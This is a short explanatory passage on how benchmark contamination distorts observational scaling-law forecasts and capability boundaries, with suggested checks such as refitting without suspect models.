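In an observational scaling law, an inflated score on one benchmark distorts the forecast for another. MMLU has a weight of 5.03 in the GSM8K formula of Ruan and colleagues, so 5 extra points on MMLU from leaked questions would raise a GSM8K forecast from 50% to 56%. If the model's GSM8K score was not inflated too, it would then fall below the forecast, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that the model is weak at mathematics.

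Contamination can also raise a capability boundary, because the boundary depends on very few models. If 100 models have the same compute, two contaminated models with the highest scores are enough to move the 98% boundary above what clean models can reach.

A forecaster can test for these distortions by refitting the curve without the suspect models, or by adding a term for newer models, like the $\theta$ that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. If the forecast changes by several points, it is safer to fit a separate curve to scores on newly written questions, even if far fewer models have such scores.
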